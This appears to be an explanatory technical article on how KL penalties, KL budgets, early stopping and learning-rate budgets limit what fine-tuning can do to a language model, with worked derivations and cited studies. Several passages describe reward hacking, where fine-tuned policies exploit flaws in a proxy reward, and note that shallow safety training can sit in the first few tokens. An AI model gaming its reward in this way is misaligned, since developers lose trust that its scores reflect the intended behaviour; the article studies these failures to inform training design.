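# KL penalties, early stopping and update budgets as limits on what a fine-tuned model can become

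## What is being limited when a language model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into a summariser, a chat assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and a long enough run can change them until little of the original model remains. To limit this change, developers may subtract a penalty from the training score when the model's behaviour departs from the original (a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the departure). They may also end training sooner than they otherwise would (early stopping), or keep the number and size of the training steps small (an update budget). These limits affect how much a model can gain from fine-tuning and how badly it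 can go wrong.

### Policies and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call that distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The base policy, or reference policy, is the model as it stood when fine-tuning began, and developers usually keep a frozen copy for comparison. The base policy can be a raw text predictor, but often it has already been through an earlier round of fine-tuning.

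The intended reward is what developers want from a response, such as a faithful summary or a correct and honest answer. A computer can rarely score that directly, so training maximises a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". How good a proxy is can also depend on which responses it scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared human judgement with ROUGE, a standard score based on the words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from their starting models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from a model they had trained further.

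Four methods recur in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, often written by people, by raising the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word). It uses no explicit reward, so the examples act as the proxy.

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model (a second network trained to predict which response people would prefer) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

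Best-of-n draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n makes the selection stronger, but the weights never change.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against the base policy. A coefficient β controls how far the policy moves from the base policy.

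### Measuring the distance from the base

The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from its base π₀ is the KL divergence. For a prompt x and responses y,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

To compute the KL divergence, we draw responses from the fine-tuned policy, take the logarithm of how many times more likely fine-tuning has made each one, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

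Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, with base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and fine-tuning moves both to 0.5. B is now five times as likely, and ln 5 is 1.609. A is 0.556 times as likely, and its logarithm is −0.588. Weighting each logarithm by the response's new probability, 0.5, and adding the results gives a KL divergence of 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.368 nats, so the common term "KL distance" is not strictly correct. The asymmetry matters more at the extremes. Moving all the probability to B, the unlikely response, gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Moving it all to A, so that B disappears, gives only 0.105. (With the policies swapped, both divergences would be infinite.) If the base policy gives some third response no probability at all, even the smallest shift towards it makes the divergence infinite. A penalty in the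 usual direction therefore strongly discourages responses that the base model would hardly ever produce, and it does little to stop rare but legitimate responses from vanishing.

If a fine-tuned policy produces only responses from a set that had total probability p under the base policy, and keeps their relative proportions, its KL divergence from the base policy is ln(1/p). A divergence of ten nats is therefore enough for a model to always do something the base model did about once in 22,000 attempts.

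Nobody can sum over every possible response, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling. They generate responses with the model in training, compute each response's log-probability under that model and under the frozen copy, and average the differences.

### Where KL control came from

The penalty enters training as a correction to the reward. In place of the proxy reward r(x, y), the run maximises

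r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where β, the KL coefficient, is the price of one nat. Control theorists, Todorov and Kappen among them, had already studied agents that maximise a reward while paying for each departure from some default behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought the idea to pretrained sequence models. Lambert places the first use of the penalty in dialogue agents, but the models in this earlier paper wrote melodies and molecules.

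For the melodies, the team trained a network on 30,000 songs, then used RL to reward it for following textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating one note too often. They kept the original network because they knew the rules were incomplete. Training on the rules alone produced notes about as probable under the original network as random picks from its 38 options. With KL control, the melodies stayed closer to the learned distribution. In all three KL-controlled or similarly anchored variants, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs still fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the results to the original network's.

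The method worked less well for molecules. The reward gave high scores to degenerate strings, such as long chains of carbon atoms, and the team had to correct it by hand. Training still produced simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the original model, which already gave carbon a high probability. A penalty for departing from the original model does little to correct a bias that model already has.

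Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied KL control to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, with an added reward for asking questions. Without KL control, the bot asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to its 30-token limit, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?". With it, the language was more realistic and became more polite and cheerful, and people rated those bots higher. However, a footnote reports that, compared with the original model before any RL, the new bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users but no better ratings for quality, so training had improved the proxy but not, as far as the ratings showed, the intended reward.

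In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) put together a recipe close to the modern one, with OpenAI's GPT-2 as the policy, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and a KL penalty tied to the pretrained model. They gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps responses varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Samples from a run without the penalty contain strings like "easily easily easily".

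The summarisation model trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick test of accuracy. If so, the flaw was in the human judgements, and limiting the model's distance from the original model would not have fixed it.

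A year later Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty, supervised their labellers much more closely, and started RL from a model already fine-tuned on summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size, though some of that gain came from writing longer summaries. According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference policy is still the most popular restraint in RL from human feedback as of 2026.

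### What a training run can reach

In learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new cases, the set of rules a training procedure can choose from is called the hypothesis class. Someone who fits straight lines to data has chosen the class of straight lines, so no amount of data will produce a curve. A larger class contains better rules, but also more rules that match the examples by accident.

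A language model's hypothesis class is the vast set of policies that some setting of its weights would produce. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used in their style tasks, and a policy assigns a probability to each one for every prompt. A fine-tuning run searches only a tiny part of this set because it starts from one setting of the weights and moves in small steps, often against a penalty. The policies it can reach under those conditions form its effective policy family. Two runs on the same network with the same data can have very different families if their limits differ.

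Of the four settings that impose most of the limits, two act on behaviour: the KL coefficient β and the KL cap K. The coefficient penalises divergence from the base policy, so a change is worthwhile only if it adds enough proxy reward to outweigh the penalty. This rules out no policy with finite divergence, but it determines where an ideal optimiser would stop, which is at the base policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. The cap sets a maximum divergence in nats and adds no penalty below it. Both depend only on the probabilities of responses to the training prompts, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on those prompts count as the same policy, even if they behave differently on others.

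The update budget consists of the number of steps T, the learning rate η, which scales the size of each step, and clipping, which reduces unusually large updates. These limit changes to the weights and do not directly limit changes to the model's responses. Behaviour may change a good deal after a small change in the weights, or hardly at all after a large one.

The early studies used several of these limits at once:

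| Setting | Acts on | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | behaviour | 0.03 (Reddit posts), 0.1 (news) | 0.05 |
| KL target | behaviour | 6 nats (descriptive style), 10 nats (positive sentiment) | none: fixed β |
| Length of run | weights | 2 million sampled responses | 1 million sampled responses |
| Learning rate η | weights | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (style), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (smaller model), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (larger model) |

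T counts update steps, so calculating it from the number of responses in a run also requires the batch size and the number of updates per batch. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues processed responses in batches of 1,024 and made four updates per batch, which comes to roughly 7,800 steps. Their KL figures are targets, not strict caps. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training, by at most 2% at a time, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. Stiennon and colleagues chose their learning rates after a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation from model size.

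Loosening any of these limits allows more policies, including some that write better summaries than any policy within the old limit and others that score well in ways nobody intended. In the sentiment experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, policies that moved further from the base model received more reward but produced less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues found that people's ratings of the summaries first rose and later fell as optimisation against the reward model continued.

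Staying close to the base model does not guarantee good behaviour. During the 2019 work, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in such a way that training still favoured natural language but maximised what labellers had marked as worst. Overnight, the model began producing only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

How much a limit helps therefore depends on how far the wanted and unwanted policies are from the base model. If the improvements developers want are a few nats away and the tricks that exploit the proxy are much further out, a tight limit will allow the improvements and exclude the tricks. If some trick is as close as the improvements, or closer, tightening the limit gives up the improvements and may still allow the trick. Which situation arises depends on the base model, the proxy and the limit, and developers may not be able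 to tell before the run ends.

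## Which policies does a KL penalty or a KL budget allow?

A KL penalty and a KL budget restrict fine-tuning in different ways, but if the optimiser always finds the best policy, each value of β leads to the same policy as some value of K. That policy has a simple formula.

### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single prompt, so that a policy is just a list of probabilities π(y), one for each response y. The penalised objective is

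J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising a quantity under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β + λ = 0.

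Neither β nor λ varies from one response to another, so the log ratio must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the exponential tilt: the base policy with each response reweighted according to its reward. To see that it really is the maximum, we can follow *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and rewrite the objective as

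J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the tilt scores higher than every other policy. If training stops before the policy reaches the tilt, the same identity shows that its score is below the maximum by β for each nat of KL divergence that remains between the two.

The odds between two responses are easier to read than the formula. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, write them as

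π_β(A) / π_β(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

If two responses earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the base model. To become as likely as a common response, a rarer one must earn 2.3β more reward for every factor of ten between their base probabilities, or 13.8β more for a factor of a million. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, a reward advantage of 0.69 is enough to offset million-to-one odds. No reward can make a response possible if its base probability is exactly zero. Neural networks almost never assign exact zeros, as Zhao points out, although the probability of a long response can be extremely small.

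Suppose the base model gives response A 90% of the time, B 9.9% of the time and C once in a thousand, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The tilt then works out as follows:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
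| β = 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 2.92 | 6.55 |

Halving β twice turns C from a rare response into nearly the only one. The factor multiplying its base probability is exp(3/β), and each halving of β squares it, from about 20 to 403 to 163,000. The arithmetic is the same whether C is a correct proof that the base model seldom finds or a string that happens to fool the reward model, so the last row could describe a much better model or a broken one.

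### From a coefficient to a budget

Now drop the penalty and impose a budget instead: maximise the expected reward, subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K. This second constraint needs a multiplier of its own. Calling it β, the quantity to maximise becomes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β [KL(π‖π₀) − K] + λ [Σ π(y) − 1].

K is a constant, so its derivative is zero, which leaves the same equation as before and therefore the same tilt. The only difference is that under a budget the developer picks K, and β must then make the tilt's divergence equal to K, whereas under a penalty the developer picks β and the divergence follows from it.

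At β = 0.5, the tilt in the example is 1.20 nats from the base, and no policy within that distance earns more reward. A policy that did would also have a higher penalised score than the tilt, which is impossible because the tilt maximises that score.

The match is also one-to-one. If t = 1/β, the tilted policy's divergence from the base policy grows with t at the rate t × Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. That rate is positive as long as the policy still produces responses with different rewards. Lowering β from infinity to zero therefore moves the policy along a single curve, farther and farther from the base policy, until it produces only top-scoring responses. In the example, the curve ends at a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, so a larger budget has no effect. A budget of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.52, where C has a probability of about 17%.

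A budget of K nats allows every policy within K nats of the base policy, good or bad, whatever the proxy. This set is often pictured as a ball around the base policy, and the curve contains only a small fraction of the policies in it. The proxy determines where on the ball's surface an ideal optimiser ends up, and a different proxy gives a different curve from the same starting point.

In practice the choice between β and K matters because of units. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, since Z absorbs it, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example, that would move C from 1.7% to 20% at an unchanged β of 1. A budget is immune to this, because doubled rewards still rank all policies in the same order. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, replaced their penalty with a hard limit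 for this reason, the relative scale of reward and KL being arbitrary. They trained simulated robots, not language models. To find the matching β they minimised a function that, for a single prompt, is

g(β) = βK + β ln Z,

with Z depending on β as above. *SPO* (2024), which takes the same approach, reports that a single limit worked in all of its test environments. In both algorithms, however, the limit applies to the distance from the latest policy and not from a frozen base, so it bounds each round of improvement and leaves the total open. The nearest equivalent in the language-model work is the KL target that Ziegler and colleagues set.

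### The tilt as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that the tilt has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then normalises. The base policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the fit to the evidence, and the tilt is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the tilt is exactly the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

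The Bayesian interpretation fits less well when β is not 1. Halving β squares the evidence term, as if the same observation had been made twice, and at β = 0.05 the same score counts twenty times. This is harmless if the score is right, but if it is wrong, the posterior concentrates on the wrong outputs.

Korbak and colleagues use the comparison to explain why training on reward alone goes badly. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or shares it among several if they tie). This collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search, so it doesn't depend on the reward being a bad proxy. They also separate two ways a training run can go wrong. The posterior may be the wrong target, or the network may fail to reach it. The second can happen because the posterior is the optimum over all distributions, and a given network may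 be unable to represent it.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning (RL) is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because methods that match a target distribution without RL work well and RL without the KL term degenerates. But the objective is the same whether it is described as RL or as Bayesian inference, so the Bayesian description cannot by itself make a run safer. They concede that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

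Conditioning the base model on the absence of a behavior prohibits that behavior. If the behavior is swearing, responses that contain a swear word get probability zero, and all others keep their relative proportions. The new policy's KL divergence from the base model depends only on how often the base model swore.

### The cost of adding or removing a behaviour

Let a behaviour be any set of responses, such as all those that contain a swear word, and let p be its total probability under the base policy. If fine-tuning changes that probability to q, then

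KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The two sides are equal when fine-tuning changes nothing else, that is, when responses keep their relative proportions both inside and outside the set. Any further change adds to the divergence. A budget of K nats therefore excludes every policy for which the right-hand side exceeds K. Solving for q gives the most that a budget can do for a behaviour of a given rarity:

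| Base probability | Cost of removing it (nats) | Highest probability within 0.1 nats | Highest probability within 1 nat | Cost of making it certain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 8.1% | 36% | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.7% | 5.9% | 20.7 |

Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to certainty requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, but 1 nat is enough to raise it to 9.5%, and 0.1 nats to 1.2%. For a rare behaviour, the divergence required is roughly proportional to the new frequency and depends only logarithmically on the original frequency. If a model answers a million questions a day and shows the behaviour once a day, a shift of 0.1 nats could raise that to about 12,000 times a day. A small divergence therefore gives developers little assurance that a behaviour will never happen.

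Removing a behaviour that has probability p takes far less KL divergence, −ln(1 − p) nats, which is close to p when p is small. Fine-tuning can therefore easily remove something the model does only occasionally, whether or not developers want to keep it. If the base model adds a warning to 5% of its answers and the proxy gives answers with warnings a slightly lower score, a policy that never warns is only about 0.05 nats from the base model.

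The KL divergence a behaviour requires depends on the base model's total probability of that behaviour, not on the probability of any particular wording. An exact 200-word reply may have an extremely small base probability, but if the base model is polite in half of its replies, a policy that is always polite needs a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. To judge whether a budget rules out a behaviour, we need to know how often the base model produces it in any form.

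### Averages over prompts and tokens

The analysis so far concerns a single prompt. Training averages the divergence over many prompts, so a small mean can include large divergences on a few of them. A mean of 1 nat per prompt could come from 1 nat on every prompt, or from no change on 93% of prompts and 13.8 nats on the other 7%, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain on each of those. If the change is confined to 1% of prompts, the same mean allows 100 nats on each.

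An optimiser can raise proxy reward by using this freedom. A budget on the average KL has a single multiplier, so the same β applies to every prompt, and along the tilt β is also the proxy reward gained per additional nat. Divergence is therefore concentrated on the prompts where it raises proxy reward most. The policy stays the same on prompts where all responses score alike, and moves a long way on prompts with a rare, high-scoring response. A separate limit for each prompt would give each its own β and prevent this concentration, but it would also hold back the prompts with the most to gain.

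Developers often want a model to change much more on some prompts than on others. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to handle unsafe requests, measured divergence separately on a safety dataset and on general prompts. The divergence was high on the safety dataset and very low on the general prompts, which the paper takes as a sign that the training left general ability alone. A single average over mostly general prompts would have been low whether the change on safety prompts was good or bad.

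The divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a per-token figure means little without the response length. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. The total can also be spread unevenly across the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that in safety-trained chat models of the time, most of the divergence from their base models lay in the first few tokens. Making refusal openings more likely was enough to bring a base model to a similar level of safety. Once a refusal has begun, the base model will mostly continue it, so the later tokens add almost no divergence. A cap on the divergence at each token would restrict such an abrupt change, but it would allow small changes at every token that add up to far more divergence over a long response.

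How the penalty enters the training code matters too. In the usual set-up for learning from human preferences, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward arrives at the end of the response and the KL penalty is spread over its tokens. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compare two versions. If the penalty is part of the reward for the whole response, each token bears the cost of all the divergence that follows it, so training also discourages openings that lead into expensive territory. If the penalty is instead a separate term at each token, every token answers only for its own divergence. Only the first version follows the true gradient of the penalised objective, so the exponential tilt is, strictly speaking, the optimum for that version alone. Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the second for reasoning models, where responses are long and rewards reliable,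 on the strength of experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. (Both versions work from sampled estimates, which bring errors of their own.)

### Measuring in the other direction

The divergence used so far is KL(π‖π₀), which the literature calls reverse KL. Swapping the policies gives forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), which is infinite if fine-tuning completely removes something π₀ can do, but rises relatively little if it adds new behaviour. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one half gives a forward KL of 0.69 nats and a reverse KL of 6.2 nats.

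The best policy changes shape as well. Zhang and Ba list the optimum for several divergences, and for forward KL the exponential gives way to a fraction,

π(y) = π₀(y) / [1 − (r(y) − λ)/β],

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the three responses of the earlier example at β = 1, this gives C a probability of 65%, where the exponential tilt gives it 1.7%. The same coefficient is thus a tight limit in one direction and a loose one in the other.

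Reverse KL suits developers who mainly worry about strange output, and forward KL suits those who worry about losing variety. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that reverse KL worked better. It suggests that forward KL kept the model's output more varied than is useful for mathematics. The test covered only one model and one kind of task, and variety matters more in open-ended writing.

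### Improbable is not the same as harmful

KL divergence in either direction depends only on probabilities. If the base model is rude in one reply out of ten, a policy that is always rude is 2.3 nats away. A policy that always uses a brilliant proof method the base model would find once in a billion attempts is 20.7 nats away. A budget of 5 nats therefore allows constant rudeness but excludes reliable use of the proof method. Even a small budget can allow policies that exploit the proxy badly, particularly if a few of the proxy's errors are enormous.

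He et al. likewise object that, in image generators, a uniform penalty restrains samples that deserve their high scores along with those that don't. They instead penalise only the samples that the proxy rates far more favourably than two other reward models do. They report that penalising about 10% of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the proxy. The method uses information about quality that the base policy alone does not contain, and it is only as good as the two extra models.

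Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, show that moving away from the base model need not harm a policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming problems in three ways. With a fixed KL penalty, both the divergence and the reward levelled off early, much as the tilt predicts for a fixed β. With no constraint, the reward rose for a while and then collapsed as the divergence shot up. In the third, the base model corrected faulty responses and training pulled the policy towards the corrected text. That policy kept moving away from the base model and gaining reward without collapsing. The gain is weaker evidence in dialogue, where the reward was a learned proxy, than in programming, where the reward came from compiling the code and running tests.

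A model can also lose an ability while its measured divergence stays small, because the penalty covers only the training prompts. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on two-option questions about cultural values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group, and always rewarded the same side. On a question where the base model was evenly split, choosing that side every time gives a KL divergence of no more than 0.69 nats. With the KL-penalised methods, models trained for the same number of steps under a weaker penalty were less able to answer from the opposite side when explicitly told to, even on topics they had not met in training. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed the opposing view.

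## How do step counts and learning rates limit how far the weights move?

An update budget acts on the weights, unlike a KL penalty or KL budget. With few steps and a small learning rate, the weights cannot move far from their pretrained values. In simple models, stopping early has nearly the same effect as training to the end with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and we can calculate how strong that penalty is.

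### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

Gradient descent lowers a loss L(w), such as the model's error on its training examples, by repeatedly moving the weights a short way downhill:

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where ∇L, the gradient, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate.

Near the starting point, a quadratic approximates any smooth loss. A quadratic loss has the advantage of splitting into independent directions, each a fixed combination of the weights. Along one of them, let w₀ be the pretrained value and w* the value that minimises the loss. The loss is then ½h(w − w*)², where h is the curvature, which is high in a narrow valley and low in a wide one. Its slope is h(w − w*), so each step multiplies the remaining gap, w − w*, by 1 − ηh. After T steps, the weights have covered a fraction

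1 − (1 − ηh)^T

of the way from w₀ to w*.

Suppose instead that we train to the end but add a penalty, ½λ(w − w₀)², for leaving the pretrained value. (This is an L2 penalty, and λ is its strength.) Training ends where the two slopes cancel, h(w − w*) + λ(w − w₀) = 0, and solving for w shows that the weights have covered a fraction

h / (h + λ).

In a very flat direction the first fraction is about ηhT and the second about h/λ. These agree if λ = 1/(ηT). In a very steep direction both fractions are close to 1 anyway. A run of T steps therefore acts roughly like a penalty of strength 1/(ηT), and doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate halves the penalty. With η = 0.1, the fractions covered are:

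| Curvature h | 100 steps | Penalty λ = 0.1 | 1,000 steps | Penalty λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

The relation between T and λ is approximate. Some λ will always match early stopping in any one direction, but *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) points out that no single λ does so for every curvature at once. With λ set by this relation, the stopped run goes a little farther than the penalised one in every direction, by up to about 30% when the learning rate is small. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning*, which follow a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, give the same relation but call the correspondence exact.

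For a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights to match early stopping exactly, each direction needs its own penalty strength. Ali and colleagues show that this strength is h / [(1 − ηh)^(−T) − 1], where h is the curvature in that direction, η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps, provided ηh is below 1 in every direction. For 100 steps at η = 0.1, the strength is 0.095 where the curvature is 0.01, 0.058 where it is 0.1, and only 0.00003 where it is 1. As with β and K, we can turn the penalty into a constraint. The stopped weights have the lowest loss of any within an ellipsoid around the pretrained weights, which extends further in directions of higher curvature.

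### Steep directions first

Gradient descent with learning rate η takes about 1/(ηh) steps to cover 63% of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature h. At η = 0.1, that means about 10 steps for a curvature of 1 and 1,000 for a curvature of 0.01. A run that stops after 100 steps has almost reached the minimum along the steeper direction but has covered only about 10% of the distance along the flatter one, where the weights remain near their pretrained values.

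Training never moves the weights along directions in which the loss has no curvature. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a frozen subspace. In a linear model with a million weights and 10,000 training examples, at least 990,000 directions are frozen, however long training runs. They studied networks that start from random weights, which keep their arbitrary initial values along the frozen directions, so they favour small initial weights. In fine-tuning, the weights keep their pretrained values along these directions.

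Noise in the training examples also does the most harm in the flat directions. Advani and Saxe's formula for the error on new examples contains a term for fitted noise, which grows during training towards a limit proportional to 1/h. Stopping early avoids most of that error but leaves some real signal unlearned. The best stopping time is later for cleaner data, but it grows only roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

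"Flat" here means flat on the fine-tuning data. A direction that hardly affects the loss on a set of summaries may matter a great deal to how the model answers medical questions. Stopping early tends to limit movement along flat directions because the fine-tuning loss has a small gradient there, whether or not those directions matter for other tasks.

### Bounds that hold for any smooth loss

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, but a weaker limit still applies. Let the learning rate shrink and the number of steps grow so that t = ηT stays fixed. Gradient descent then becomes a continuous motion, known as gradient flow. The weights move at speed ‖∇L‖, the size of the gradient, and the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖². The distance from the start cannot exceed the length of the path, which is the integral of the speed, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that in turn:

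‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ ∫ ‖∇L‖ ds ≤ √(t ∫ ‖∇L‖² ds) = √(t × fall in loss).

If the loss falls by 0.4 over a run with t = 10, the weights end at most 2 units from where they began. A run four times as long can move the weights at most twice as far for the same fall in loss. With finite but small enough steps, the bound is √2 times larger.

The same argument works for reinforcement learning if we replace the fall in loss with the rise in expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the path's length is at most √t, whatever the reward measures. The bound assumes exact gradients, but real runs estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples, and the noise in those estimates moves the weights without improving the loss.

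Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, then multiplies by the learning rate η. The ratio is about 1 if the gradient keeps the same sign and smaller if it fluctuates. Each weight therefore moves by at most roughly η per step, and ηT over a run of T steps. This limit is rough because, under the usual settings, a weight whose gradient has been near zero can jump by about 3η when a large gradient arrives. A run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move a weight by about 0.01. If the weight's updates go up and down at random, it would end only about 0.0003 from its starting value.

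If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηT, so a rate that declines steadily to zero allows half the movement of a constant one. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues ran for about 7,800 steps with a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, which would allow each weight to move by 0.11 under Adam if the rate stayed constant.

These limits apply to each weight separately, so small movements can add up to a large total distance. If each of a billion weights moves by 0.01, the total Euclidean distance is 0.01 × √10⁹, or about 316. Whether the model's behaviour changes much depends on which weights move together, and the limits don't show that.

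Gradient clipping also limits movement. If every gradient larger than some size c is scaled down to c, plain gradient descent can move the weights no farther than cηT in T steps at learning rate η. Adam already divides out the overall size of the gradients, so clipping under Adam mostly dampens sudden spikes.

### What theorists have proved

The rough match between stopping and penalising holds well beyond a single quadratic valley. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) studied kernel regression, which fits flexible curves to noisy data by gradient descent. They proved that the running sum of the step sizes acts as the penalty setting, provided the steps are small enough and don't grow during the run. The total therefore matters, rather than how a run divides it into steps. In one of their simulations, with 100 data points and a step size of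 0.25, the error reached its minimum by about 20 steps, a total of 5, and then rose as the curve began to fit the noise.

Raskutti and colleagues also derived a rule that computes the stopping time from the training data and the noise level, without setting any examples aside. Up to that time, with high probability, the squared error is at most about 1.5 divided by the running total. After it, the expected error has a lower bound that rises with further training. The rule stops training sooner when the family of curves is more flexible. Its guarantee assumes that the data are the truth plus random noise, so it does not apply to a proxy reward with systematic errors.

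For linear regression, Ali and colleagues proved that when gradient flow is stopped at time t, its expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) at λ = 1/t. The constant comes from the two fractions we derived earlier. The error comes partly from signal not yet learned and partly from noise already fitted. Gradient flow moves farther than ridge in every direction, so it leaves less signal unlearned but fits more noise. The error from noise is proportional to the square of the fraction covered, and gradient flow covers at most 1.2985 times as much as ridge, so its error from noise is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. If we tune both methods optimally and average over possible true weights, gradient flow's error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

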